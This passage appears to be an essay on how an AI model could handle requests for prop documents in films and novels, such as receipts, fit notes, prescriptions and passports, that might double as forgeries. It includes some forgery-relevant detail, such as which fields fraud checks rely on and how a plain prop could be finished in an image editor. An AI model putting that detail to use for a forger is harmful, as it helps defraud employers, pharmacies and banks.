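The example also assumes that the system can detect the combination. A model might be able to confirm that a restaurant exists, but it usually can't check whether the user ate there on Thursday. It would have to rely on clues, such as a recent date or an oddly exact total, and would sometimes be wrong. Dishonest users might also change their requests once they learned what attracted attention. That would make them harder to identify, but those who stopped asking for a real restaurant would get a less useful receipt.

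Even if 44% of the users in the suspicious group plan to make a false claim, most of the group are honest. Refusing all 68 would turn away 38 film-makers to stop 30 claims, worth £1,800 at £60 a dinner. The system could instead make each receipt with an invented restaurant and a date from the script. Most of the 38 film-makers would still have a usable prop, and the other 30 users would have a receipt from a restaurant that a clerk couldn't find.

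For an opioid prescription, which could lead to an overdose, the same 44% would justify refusing.

### Objections

Some props have to be exact because a director may want a close-up and viewers at home can pause the film to look for mistakes, so the spelling, sums and general design should be right. The prop rarely needs a valid number, though, because viewers can't look up a passport in a government database. The British passport agency keeps the number and code off screen even when the production has a genuine passport.

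A plot can depend on a detail used to check whether a document is real. Suppose a detective exposes a spy because the code on his passport gives the wrong date of birth. The film needs a code that is visibly wrong, and a designer can make the relevant characters large and leave the rest out of focus. Here the model should ask what the audience has to notice.

**A real brand may matter to the story.** A film about an actual expenses scandal or a satire of a famous coffee chain loses something if every business in it is imaginary. Film industry custom is a poor guide to what the law allows. In *A Glance Inside The Clearance Culture*, Nazer (2012) says producers seek permission for trademarks whether or not they legally need it, and calls the practice a system of self-censorship. An AI company that banned every real name would impose the same caution on users who, unlike producers, have no insurer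 to satisfy.

If the story needs a real brand, the brand matters even when nobody presents the document as real, though it would also help a forger. The model can still reduce the risk by changing something else. A receipt from a real restaurant dated 1994 suits a film about a 1990s scandal, and no employer will reimburse it now. A satirical receipt can list a flat white at £900. Such changes work less well in a realistic story set this month, so the model may have to accept some risk of a false expense claim.

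A user's own name on a prop is weak evidence by itself, and refusing because of it would be unfair, because honest people use their own names too. Student directors often act in their own films, and beginners use whatever name comes to mind first. People also let friends use their names, and August advises a writer who wants to keep a friend's name in a script to have the friend sign a release. The user's own name matters more on a sick note that also has a real clinic and next week's dates. The model could offer to use a character's name, which wouldn't hurt most stories, and take into account any reason the user gives for needing the real one.

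The objection that a forger can finish the document elsewhere is largely correct. Someone could ask for a plain prop receipt, then add a real restaurant's name in an ordinary image editor. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* lists Qwen-Image 2.1, an openly downloadable image model that can edit a chosen part of a picture on the user's own computer. If the AI leaves out the name, a determined forger has perhaps ten more minutes of work.

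But many people who cheat on expenses aren't determined forgers. An employee who has lost a receipt and wants a quick replacement may give up if making one takes a second program and some care. Edits can also introduce the mismatched details that software looks for, and the invisible watermark may still be detectable. Nobody has measured how many people give up, so an AI company shouldn't claim that leaving out the details that checkers look for prevents much fraud. The argument for leaving them out is that it might prevent some fraud with little inconvenience to honest users.

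Leaving out a detail no longer hinders a forger if the model explains why the detail matters. For example, a note that a number was left off because a pharmacist would look for it shows the forger what to add. The film-maker needs to know what has changed, so that nobody is surprised on set, but not how the check works.

### A receipt for a short film

The model should draw the receipt that the wife in the student's film finds in a coat pocket. The dishes should be legible, the sums should add up, and the paper can have creases and a wine stain. The film doesn't need a real restaurant's name, so the model can invent one.

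The model usually doesn't need to ask anything. The date could matter, because the audience may need to see that the husband had dinner for two on the night he claimed to be working late. If the script doesn't give a date, the model can leave out the year or choose a date that fits the season. It should leave out any real address, telephone number or tax number, and mention briefly that the restaurant is fictional.

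If the student names a real restaurant, the AI can ask whether the story depends on it. A student film-maker may already have considered whether the name is needed. Regent University's *Script Clearance Checklist* (2021) requires student producers to list every business, product and organisation named in the script, as well as characters with both a first name and a surname. If the student says the scene is set in a well-known local restaurant, and the rest of the receipt is plainly part of the story, the AI should include the name. Students with no particular reason for using it will probably accept a substitute.

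Refusal is justified if the user mentions an employer or an expense claim, or uploads a genuine recent receipt and wants only the total increased. A later request to remove the invisible watermark is a reason to refuse the removal. If the receipt also names a real restaurant and is dated last Thursday, the request is a reason to stop helping with the receipt.

### A sick note in a novel

A novelist usually needs only the text of a sick note, so the model can write it as a short passage in the book. A British fit note offers more material for a plot than a statement that someone is ill. DWP explains that a health professional can say a patient "may be fit for work" with changes such as shorter hours or different duties, and can add practical advice. If a suspect's note says he shouldn't drive, for example, a witness who saw him driving on the night of the murder becomes much more interesting.

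The useful questions for a novelist are about the setting. Fit notes didn't exist before 2010, and until 2022 only doctors could issue them, so a physiotherapist in a scene set in 2015 couldn't have written one. Since 2022, nurses, occupational therapists, pharmacists and physiotherapists have also been able to issue them.

The model should invent the patient, the health professional and the practice. It doesn't need to reproduce the official form. Some novels include pictures of letters and other papers, and a model can draw one with the invented practice's name at the top.

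Plain text isn't automatically safe. American employers have to accept a complete medical certificate in any format, so a typed note with a real doctor's contact details could be a forgery even without an image. If a user wants a note in their own name, from a real local clinic, covering next Monday to Wednesday, the model should offer to change all three details. If the user insists on keeping them, the model should refuse, because a novel almost never needs them.

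### A prescription in a drama

The model can supply a slip with an invented clinic, the character's name and an illegible signature. It should include the drug's name only if viewers need to read it. A scene about a worried father collecting medicine for his daughter probably needs only the daughter's name, but a scene about addiction may depend on the name of a particular opioid.

A prop prescription should leave out the prescriber's registration number, the patient's address and any code that a pharmacy system could read. American pharmacists can't consider filling a prescription for a controlled drug unless it has all 12 required items, so a prop with only three or four of them should fail at the counter. On screen, the actor's thumb can cover the empty part of the form.

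The model should ask the writer what has to be visible on screen. If the prescription slip only appears for a second in someone's hand, a nearly blank one will do. A present-day drama might not need paper at all, since many doctors now send prescriptions electronically. The writer could show the character picking up a pharmacy bag instead.

The model should refuse a prescription slip more readily than a receipt. A real prescriber's name is enough reason to refuse that version of the slip, whatever the user says about the drama, and the model can offer an invented doctor instead. The model should decline to draw the slip at all if the user wants every field filled in, or puts their own name and address on a prescription for a controlled drug. This will occasionally frustrate an honest art director, who can add the missing words by hand.

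### A passport in a thriller

The easiest solution is to use an invented country. The model can then draw a whole passport, with a crest, a portrait and an elaborate border, and the production can show all of it. The model can also make hundreds of passports for a border-guard game if the countries are invented.

Many thrillers need a passport from a real country, because an invented one wouldn't suit a British spy. The model should then ask which part of the passport the audience will see, as the British agency asks which pages a company will film. A closed cover in the hero's hand may be enough. If the photo page must appear, the model can draw it at an angle, with the character's portrait and name visible and a thumb over the number and code. The result would work as a storyboard or a brief insert, but a bank that asks for the whole page should reject it.

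A production that wants an exact British passport should apply to the passport agency. Even television and theatre productions need permission to reproduce one, according to HM Passport Office's *Copyright and trademarks (accessible version)*. The agency lends specimen passports only to companies it considers legitimate and reputable, and charges a fee. These conditions may exclude a teenager making a spy film at home, so the partly covered picture is still useful.

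The model should refuse to draw a flat, complete photo page from a real country's passport with a plausible number and machine-readable code. It should refuse even a sincere film-maker, because anyone who later obtained the file could try to open a bank account with it. The same applies to a prescription with a real prescriber's name. The film explanation is even harder to believe if the user asks for the passport page to be shown lying on a carpet, or for a selfie of the person holding it.
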